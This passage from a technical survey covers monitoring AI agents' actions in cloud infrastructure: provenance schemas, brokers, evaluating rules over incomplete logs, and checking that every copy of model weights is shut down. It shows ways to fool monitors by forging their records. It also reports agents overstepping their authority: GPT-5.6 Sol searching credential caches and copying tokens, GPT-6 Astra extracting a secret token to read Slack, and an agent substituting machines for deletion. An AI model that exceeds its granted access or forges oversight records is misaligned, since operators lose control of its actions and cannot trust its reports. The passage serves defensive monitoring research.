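The result covers only this family of attacks. Kekatos and colleagues point out that the binding fails if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or compromise the tool that answers it. They also inserted the lines into finished runs, so no attacker could adapt. An attacker might, for example, send the user a very small payment, after which a genuine lookup would return the attacker's account as a past sender. Kekatos and colleagues propose that a trusted contact must also predate the session, but this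 would not stop an attacker who sent the payment a day earlier.

A benchmark therefore cannot show whether the weak or the strengthened rule is safe unless it includes an attack on the monitor's records.

The same binding works for machines. The runtime can write created(a,m1) only when m1 appears in the provider's reply to a creation request that the runtime sent for agent a. A claim in a file or message that agent a created m9 then has no effect on P1.

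### Missing fields and the twelve-field schema

Kekatos and colleagues also proposed that a contact must predate the session, that an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and that a new payee needs explicit confirmation. They could not test any of these three conditions because the recorded runs lack the necessary fields. None of the three collections contains real timestamps, the state of the system before and after an action, or a label for irreversible actions. Calls to approval tools occur in six STAC chains, two R-Judge records and no AgentDojo runs.

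An extra field would not fix the lack of approvals in benchmarks such as AgentDojo, where the user has no turn in which to give one. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, whose policy requires the agent to obtain confirmation before it changes data. These runs average about seven user messages, and 52.5% contain explicit permission before a call that changes data. STAC's conversations also have several turns, but only three of the 483 chains contain permission before the harmful step.

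They propose that every event in future benchmarks should have twelve fields. For the coding agent, these could serve the following purposes.

| Fields | Use |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | order events and check time limits |
| `actor`, `session_id` | identify who made the call and in which run |
| `tool`, `action` | determine the type of event, such as a deletion |
| `object`, `recipient` | identify the machine or file, and who receives it |
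| `source`, `trust_domain` | trace a value and determine whether an attacker could have written it |
| `approval_id` | connect an action to the permission that covers it |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | check whether a machine existed before and after the call |

The two state fields can help detect a forged creation. If m9 already existed before the supposed creation call, that call did not create it. But when several agents work in the same account, the fields don't show who created a new machine, because another agent may have created it between the two checks.

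The schema has no separate field for the true origin. If the template service creates m1, the natural value of `actor` is the template service. The session ID could serve as an origin label, but only if every service in the chain copies it. Kekatos and colleagues argue that recording the fields adds little overhead because the runtime has all of them when it calls a tool. The runtime does have them for many local tools, but not for a commit that results in ten machines being created several minutes later.

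The agent must also be unable to change the value that links a record to its run. According to *The Stochastic Deputy*, records keyed on an editable session file ended up under the wrong run.

### Sources of single arguments

One call can combine values from several places. In delete_machine(id = m1, project = p2), the machine's ID might come from the user and the project's name from a web page. A record that lists only one source for the whole call omits this difference. *Agent-Sentry* therefore tracks sources for individual arguments and treats an argument from an unknown source as hostile.

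That default suits any rule in which a good source excuses an action, because a gap in the record then causes a false alarm instead of a missed violation. The number of false alarms depends on how well the system can trace values that the model has changed. If the model shortens a name, joins two strings or calculates a date, a search for the exact value in earlier messages finds nothing. A short value such as 10, however, may occur in many messages, both trustworthy and hostile.

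Reference IDs, which *SecureClaw* uses, can avoid this search. In a simple design, the runtime stores each value with its source and gives the model a short ID, such as ref7. The model puts ref7 into its next call, and the runtime replaces the ID with the stored value. The source then comes from the runtime's table, and the model can't alter the value by miscopying it.

Reference IDs could have helped in the case of the three virtual machines. If the runtime had recorded the user as the source of the three machines the user named, and a tool's listing as the source of the three substitutes, a rule that allowed deletion only for IDs from the user would have stopped the substitution. Reference IDs don't prevent the model from choosing the wrong machine among those the user named, and they are less useful for text that the model has to read and rewrite.

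### PROV as a common vocabulary

An operator who combines records from a runtime, a build service and a cloud provider needs a common format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published one for provenance, called PROV, in 2013. It describes entities (such as files and machines), activities (such as a build job) and agents. In PROV, an agent is anything responsible for an activity, including a person, a company or a program.

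In slightly simplified notation, the creation of m1 by the template service could appear as follows:

```
wasGeneratedBy(m1, launch1)
wasInformedBy(launch1, r1)
wasAssociatedWith(launch1, template)
actedOnBehalfOf(template, a, launch1)
wasAttributedTo(m1, a)
```

The activity launch1 created m1 using an output of build job r1. The template service carried out launch1 on behalf of agent a, so the last line attributes m1 to a. PROV therefore records the immediate caller and the responsible agent separately, as P1 to P3 require. The fourth line needs to name launch1 because the template service also works for other agents. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the PROV vocabulary to AI agents, adding types for their tools, prompts and calls to language models.

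PROV can also describe who wrote a record. A bundle is a named set of PROV statements that counts as an entity, so it can have its own author and creation time. If the agent and the provider both supply statements about m1, the monitor can keep them in separate bundles and use only the provider's to excuse a deletion.

Using the PROV vocabulary does not make a statement true. An agent that writes wasAttributedTo(m9, a) produces valid PROV whether or not the attribution is correct. A validator can find contradictions, such as an activity that uses a file before the file exists, but it can't detect a false creator if the entry is consistent with the rest of the record.

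### Creator tags from cloud providers

A cloud provider is in a good position to record that a machine exists, because it creates the machine and assigns its ID. AWS can add a tag called `aws:createdBy`, which identifies the account, user or role session behind the creation request. Customers cannot edit tags whose names begin with `aws:`, so an agent with permission to change ordinary tags cannot forge this one. Azure similarly records who created many types of resource, and when.

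The AWS tag has several gaps:

- The company has to activate it, and AWS does not add it to resources that already exist.
- It covers only some services and regions, and AWS does not guarantee that every supported resource receives it.
- It appears in billing data instead of among a machine's ordinary tags, so it is of little use to a monitor that has to decide before a deletion.
- It identifies the caller, which for the ten machines is the template service's role session or that of the build service.

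Some companies instead run a program that reads the provider's audit log and adds their own creator tag to new machines. They can choose what the tag contains, including the agent's task, but the program adds it some time after the machine is created. An agent may delete a machine before the program tags it, and anyone with permission to edit tags can change the creator tag.

A provider also identifies the credential, not the program that used it. OpenAI describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden credential caches and copied access tokens to another machine to restart a failed job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised the search or the copying. In a simulation of GPT-6 Astra's use inside OpenAI, the model extracted a secret token from a running service and read Slack messages as that service. If an agent created a machine with such a token, the provider's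 record would name the service instead of the agent, which would affect P1 to P3 in the same way as a missing creation record.

That simulation covered 54,218 coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, but Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. Using credentials that expire quickly and work only from one machine limits the problem, as does keeping other services' credentials where the agent cannot read them.

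### The broker and comparison of records

A broker handles both the agent's request and the provider's reply, so it can connect a task to a permanent ID without relying on what the agent reports. In Zhu and Wang's method, the broker also quarantines each new resource until checks are complete, so the creation record can exist before the agent can use or delete the resource. A tagging program that works from an audit log can't guarantee this.

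The broker's record is only as reliable as its method of identifying callers. The broker should therefore give each task its own credential and ignore any name the agent puts in the request.

The operator can detect many errors by comparing the broker's records with the provider's. Each creation request should have an ID that appears in both. If one record is missing, the likely cause depends on which one.

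| Broker's record | Provider's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | the request produced the machine |
| present | missing | the request failed, the provider's log is late, or the broker's record is false |
| missing | present | something created the machine without going through the broker |

For a machine in the last row, a kernel-level recording of the agent's computer may show which program contacted the provider. The comparison works only if the agent cannot write to either log. Even then, it cannot correct an error that appears in both logs, such as a wrong task name that the broker passed to the provider.

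For P1, the monitor should take the machine's ID and creation time from the provider, and the agent's task from the broker or the runtime. It should accept the creation as justification for a deletion only when both records exist and their request IDs match. For P2 and P3, a missing creation would hide a violation, so one credible record is enough to count a machine against the agent.

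## Verdicts when identities remain uncertain

Instrumentation can leave some identifiers unresolved. For example, a cloud provider may create a machine but its reply may get lost, so the log shows that agent a created something but not what. The log can then contain created(a,?1), where ?1 stands for an identifier not yet determined. A monitor can still reach verdicts that don't depend on the missing identifier.

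### Certain and possible violations

A trace with gaps of this kind is an incomplete database, a set of tables in which some entries are unknown. As Gheerbrant and colleagues use the term, a valuation gives each unknown a definite value, which is the same wherever that unknown occurs. Each valuation produces one complete trace that the incomplete trace might represent. A valuation is consistent if it doesn't contradict the monitor's other information.

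- A certain violation is a violation under every consistent valuation.
- A possible violation is a violation under at least one consistent valuation.

If no consistent valuation produces a violation, the agent has certainly complied. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, similarly defines a monitor's verdicts as what an observer knows. The verdict is "true" if the property holds in every execution that fits the observations, "false" if it holds in none, and "?" otherwise.

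Consider P1 on the trace created(a,?1), created(a,m2), deleted(a,m7), deleted(a,m2).

| Value of ?1 | Deletion of m7 | Deletion of m2 |
|---|---|---|
| m7 | complies | complies |
| anything else | violates P1 | complies |

The deletion of m7 is only a possible violation. The deletion of m2 certainly complies, because the log records m2's creation under the same name.

Other records can settle whether ?1 is m7. Suppose each request creates exactly one machine, and the provider's log links the request behind ?1 to m7. Then ?1 must be m7, and the agent has complied. Database programs derive such equalities with the chase, a procedure that repeatedly equates values that a constraint forces to be equal. If the provider's inventory already listed m7 before the agent made its request, ?1 can't be m7 and the violation is certain.

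A trace can also show that a rule was broken without showing which event broke it. In the trace created(a,?1), deleted(a,m7), deleted(a,m8), either deletion could be legitimate, but ?1 can't be both machines, so the agent has violated P1 at least once. A monitor that judges each deletion separately misses this violation because neither deletion is certain to break the rule on its own.

### Naive evaluation

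Checking every valuation would take too long, but some rules don't require it. Database researchers call the existential-positive formulas described earlier unions of conjunctive queries, or simply conjunctive queries if they contain no "or". According to Gheerbrant and colleagues, Imielinski and Lipski proved in 1984 that for every such query Q and incomplete database D,

```
cert(Q, D) = Q(D)
```

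The left side contains the answers that hold under every valuation. The right side is the result of naive evaluation, which runs the query as usual and treats each unknown as a new constant, different from all other values. The proof has two parts:

1. One of the valuations really does give every unknown a new and distinct value. A certain answer has to hold under this valuation, so naive evaluation finds it.
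2. Any other valuation only merges some of these values. Merging preserves the answers to such queries, as the earlier result on homomorphisms shows, so every answer that naive evaluation finds is certain.

The theorem covers P4, whose violation condition is a conjunctive query. Suppose the trace is secret(?1), secret(f2), sent(a,?1), sent(a,f2), sent(a,f3). Here ?1 stands for the same unidentified file in both events. The logging program may be able to link such events because, for example, both used the same open handle. Naive evaluation reports the transfers of ?1 and f2, and both are certain violations. The transfer of f3 is only a possible violation, since ?1 could be f3.

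The theorem doesn't cover P1 because P1's violation condition contains a negation. In the earlier trace, naive evaluation treats ?1 as different from m7 and reports the deletion as a violation, although the violation isn't certain. For P1, naive evaluation finds the possible violations.

The two repair policies described earlier are strict matching, which treats doubtful names as different, and loose matching, which treats them as the same. These policies are enough to judge single deletions and transfers if any unknown could have any identifier as its value.

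| Rule | Strict matching finds | Loose matching finds |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | possible violations | certain violations |
| P4 | certain violations | possible violations |

MonPoly and similar monitors match strictly, but an extra event lets them find both kinds for P1. If the log adds gap(a) whenever agent a creates a machine whose identifier is unresolved, the two search formulas for a deletion of a known machine m are

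```
possible   deleted(a,m) ∧ ¬ONCE created(a,m)
certain    deleted(a,m) ∧ ¬ONCE created(a,m) ∧ ¬ONCE gap(a)
```

Matching one pair of identifiers at a time produces too many possible violations when rules have exceptions. Suppose an agent may send a secret file only if someone has approved that file, and the trace is secret(?1), approved(?1), sent(a,f2). If ?1 is f2, the file was secret but approved. If ?1 is another file, f2 wasn't secret. The agent complied in both cases, but a monitor that checks secrecy and approval separately finds that f2 may be secret and may lack approval, so it reports a possible violation.

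### The cost of the general case

Three unresolved names can be grouped in five ways: all separate, all the same, or any one of the three pairs together. Ten names allow 115,975 groupings, and 15 allow about 1.4 billion. These figures count only the ways unresolved names can match one another. If any of the ten names could also match one known identifier, the count for ten rises to 678,570.

Naive evaluation avoids this growth because it checks only the grouping in which every name refers to a separate entity. For other kinds of condition, the table shows how evaluation time grows with the trace's length when the rule is fixed. "Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

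| Violation condition | Finding certain violations | Method |
|---|---|---|
| union of conjunctive queries, such as P4 | polynomial | naive evaluation |
| also "for all", but no negation | polynomial | naive evaluation |
| conjunctive queries combined with "and", "or" and "not" | polynomial | rewritten query |
| any first-order condition | coNP-complete | search through valuations in the worst case |

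The result for "for all" comes from Grahne and Moallemi, and the others appear in Gheerbrant and colleagues. P1 fits the third row if the monitor checks one deletion at a time, because the check then subtracts one conjunctive query (the agent created this machine earlier) from another (the agent deleted it). Gheerbrant and colleagues show how to rewrite such queries so that an ordinary SQL database can find the certain answers. With constraints such as "each request creates one machine", the rewritten query may need recursion.

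A problem is coNP-complete if it is among the hardest problems for which a "no" answer has a short proof. Here that proof is a single valuation under which no violation occurs. No known method always decides quickly whether such a valuation exists.

P3's limit of three live machines illustrates the difficulty. Suppose several records list agent a's live machines under names that nobody has matched, and the monitor knows that certain pairs of names belong to different machines. If each name is a point and a line joins each pair known to differ, the agent may have complied exactly when the points can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This is graph three-colouring, a standard hard problem. Gheerbrant and colleagues use the same correspondence in their proofs, with an unknown for each point and a value for each colour.

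P1 is easier to check, even for the whole trace. If every deletion has a known identifier, the monitor only needs to check whether it can pair each unexplained machine with a different unresolved creation that came before the machine's deletion. This is a matching problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. With 10 unresolved creations and 11 unexplained machines, no such pairing exists, so the agent has certainly broken the rule.

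### Monitors that accept incomplete logs

Several monitors work with incomplete logs, though mostly logs with missing or late events. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, use three truth values: true, false and unknown. Their algorithms accept events in any order, and later information can turn "unknown" into "true" or "false" but never reverses a definite verdict. Their prototype handled hundreds to thousands of events per second, depending on the rule. *POLIMON* (2024) describes a tool based on this work.

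The monitor calculates the truth value of a formula from the values of its parts, so if p is unknown, "p or not p" is also unknown, although it must be true. The approved file above causes the same problem, because the value "unknown" doesn't record that the mark and the approval depend on the same ?1.

The algorithm in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) checks the conditions that can be decided from the log and returns a residual policy containing only the open ones, instead of a bare "unknown". For the deletion of m7, the residual policy could be the single condition "agent a created m7 at position 1". When more information arrives, the algorithm checks only the residual policy. Some conditions always require a person, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious. Garg and colleagues estimate that a program could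 decide every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses of the US health privacy rule that concern sending information, and at least 80% of the conditions in 24 others.

*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) applies abduction to incomplete logs of business processes. Abduction means inferring facts that would explain an observation.

A monitor that must answer by a deadline sometimes has to answer "unknown". Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove that when an attacker can suppress events, no monitor can have all three of these properties for rules that combine evidence from several computers:

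- sound: it gives no false alarms and no false assurances of compliance;
- decisive: it never answers "unknown";
- available: it always answers by the deadline.

The proof, like Zhu and Wang's argument about transaction records, compares two runs that the monitor cannot distinguish but that require different verdicts. It also applies to the deletion of m7, because the trace is the same whether or not ?1 is m7.

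Kekatos and colleagues also distinguish violations that a set of events can prove, such as those of P4, from violations that depend on something not having happened, such as those of P1. To establish a violation of P1, the monitor needs a record of creations that is known to be complete. Numbering the events isn't enough, because losing the last event leaves no visible gap. In their tests with a simulated drone swarm, each drone therefore reported its highest event number at regular intervals. Leaving out these reports saved 24 of 364 bytes per drone per interval, but the monitor then gave false assurances in 25 of 72 checks.

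Their monitor attaches a time to each verdict, and every drone has confirmed that its record is complete up to that time. The monitor can then give a definite verdict on that part of the run while the rest remains open. A monitor with unresolved identifiers could do the same and report, for example, that P1 certainly held until just before m7 was deleted.

These methods have had little testing on tampered logs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion detection systems reason about time, discusses two formal approaches to monitoring under incomplete observation and notes that nobody has evaluated either on manipulated audit data.

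### Counterparts instead of fixed identity

Valuations are based on the assumption that each name refers to exactly one object, even if the monitor hasn't identified which. This assumption fails for model weights, because copying M leaves two equally good candidates for the name "M".

Counterpart semantics drops the assumption that every state has the same set of objects. *A Presheaf Semantics for Quantified Temporal Logics* (Gadducci and Trotta, 2021) introduces it with an item that exists in one state of a system, is missing from the next, and then reappears. In a logic with one fixed set of objects, such as MFOTL, the item that reappears has to be the same one. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that each possible world has its own objects and that a counterpart relation connects objects in different worlds. In the temporal version, each state has its own objects, and the relation links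 them to objects in the next state.

Gadducci, Laretto and Trotta (2023), in *Specification and verification of a linear-time temporal logic for graph transformation*, allow an object to have any number of counterparts. The relation can then represent every change that causes trouble for fixed identifiers:

| Change | Pairs in the relation |
|---|---|
| f becomes g (renaming) | (f, g) |
| someone copies f to g | (f, f) and (f, g) |
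| u and v become w (merging) | (u, w) and (v, w) |
| someone destroys f | no pair that starts with f |
| someone creates f, or recreates it after its destruction | no pair that ends with f |

The monitor finds an object's counterparts several steps later by following the pairs from state to state. An object may have several counterparts by then, so a rule about its future has to specify whether it must hold for some or all of them. The logic of Gadducci and colleagues has separate operators for the two cases.

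Suppose an engineer copies model M, which gives it two counterparts, w1 and w2. The company then wants to check the rule "model M is shut down". The predicate off(w) holds if no process is running the weights w.

| Situation | Some counterpart is off | Every counterpart is off |
|---|---|---|
| w1 is off, w2 is running | true | false |
| both are off | true | true |
| both have ceased to exist | false | true |

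The "some" reading accepts a shutdown while w2 is still running, so it is wrong for a safety rule. The "every" reading gives the right result in all three situations. In the last one, it holds because no counterpart remains that could violate it. But it would also hold if M could no longer be traced in the log, so a monitor should treat an untraceable object as unresolved rather than destroyed.

The "every" operator in this logic also requires a single moment at which all counterparts are off. Suppose w1 is off on Monday while w2 runs, and w2 is off on Tuesday while w1 runs. Each copy has been off at some time, but M has never been completely off, so the operator correctly rejects this case. A monitor that checked separately whether each copy had ever stopped would accept it.

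Many monitoring algorithms evaluate "eventually φ" one step at a time, as "φ holds now, or eventually φ holds from the next state". Gadducci and colleagues show that such step-by-step laws fail when objects can have several counterparts, but hold when every object has at most one. A monitor that allows copying therefore has to track and check M's current counterparts as a group.

The monitor also needs a source for the pairs in the relation. Records of renaming, creation and deletion supply most of the pairs for files and machines. For weights, the pairs can come from matching digests, records of conversion and fine-tuning, or tests of common descent, and which of these count depends on the criterion for a copy. A missing pair can make the monitor overlook a running copy under the "every" reading, and a false pair can make it raise an alarm about an unrelated model. If one pair is doubtful,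 the monitor can evaluate the rule both with and without it. A violation that occurs in both cases is certain, and one that occurs in only one case is possible.

Gadducci and colleagues implemented their logic in the proof assistant Agda, which lets them check proofs about formulas by computer. The implementation isn't a monitor and doesn't read logs. In 2021, Gadducci and Trotta wrote that, as far as they knew, counterpart semantics was sparsely used in quantified temporal logics. An operator who wants the "every" reading today could compute M's counterparts with recursive rules, such as those in FORGE, and then check whether any of them is running.

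### Blocking, asking and logging

The operator can block definite violations and allow actions that definitely comply. When a violation is possible but not certain, the monitor can block the action, ask a person, or log the case and let the agent continue. Under P2 the agent's action is finishing the task, so if the monitor blocks it, the agent can't finish until someone has accounted for every machine.

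| Response | Error it accepts under P1 | Error it accepts under P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Block | the agent can't delete a machine that it created | the agent can't finish although it has cleaned up |
| Ask a person | delay, and either of the other errors if the answer is wrong | delay, and either of the other errors if the answer is wrong |
| Log only | the agent deletes someone else's machine | one of the agent's machines keeps running |

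Errors under P1 are harder to correct than errors under P2. A deleted machine may be gone for good, while a forgotten one costs money until somebody finds it. It therefore makes sense to block or ask under P1, but only log under P2 and check the unresolved machines later. Blocking under P1 follows the same principle as Agent-Sentry, which treats arguments from unknown sources as hostile.

The costs can be compared directly if someone can estimate the probability p that the deletion is a violation. If a wrongful deletion costs L and blocking a legitimate one costs c, blocking is cheaper than allowing when

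```
p · L > (1 − p) · c
```

With L = 10,000 dollars and c = 20 dollars, this holds for any p above about 0.2%. The share of valuations that produce a violation is not an estimate of p, because the valuations need not be equally likely.

Blocking under P1 can also cause a violation of P2. If m7 is the agent's own machine and the monitor blocks its deletion, the machine is still running at the end of the task. Someone then has to identify the machine or take over the cleanup. Otherwise the agent may try to satisfy P2 by deleting a different machine.

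A person can often find information that the log lacks, for example by looking up m7 in the provider's console. The residual policy of Garg and colleagues is a good basis for deciding what to ask that person. "Did agent a create m7 at position 1?" is easier to answer correctly than "Allow this deletion?", and the answer also resolves ?1 for later events.

In swarm experiments by Kekatos and colleagues, fixed assumptions about whether a silent drone had left the swarm led to false or unresolved verdicts. Each of four drones had to observe one sector, and one of them either left the swarm or stayed but could no longer report. A monitor that treated a silent drone as having left wrongly reported 24 times that the remaining drones had met their obligations. A monitor that treated the drone as still a member made no such false reports, but it left 27 checks unresolved that a record of the departure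 would have settled. When drones recorded their departures as events, the monitor avoided both problems. Each version ran on only six simulated missions, so the counts illustrate the trade-off but don't predict error rates elsewhere.

Logging alone is risky under P1 if the monitor judges each deletion separately. After one unresolved creation, an agent could delete any number of other people's machines, because each deletion would be only a possible violation. The pairing test limits this to one machine. Once the agent has deleted m7, ?1 can't also account for m8, so the monitor should block the deletion of m8.
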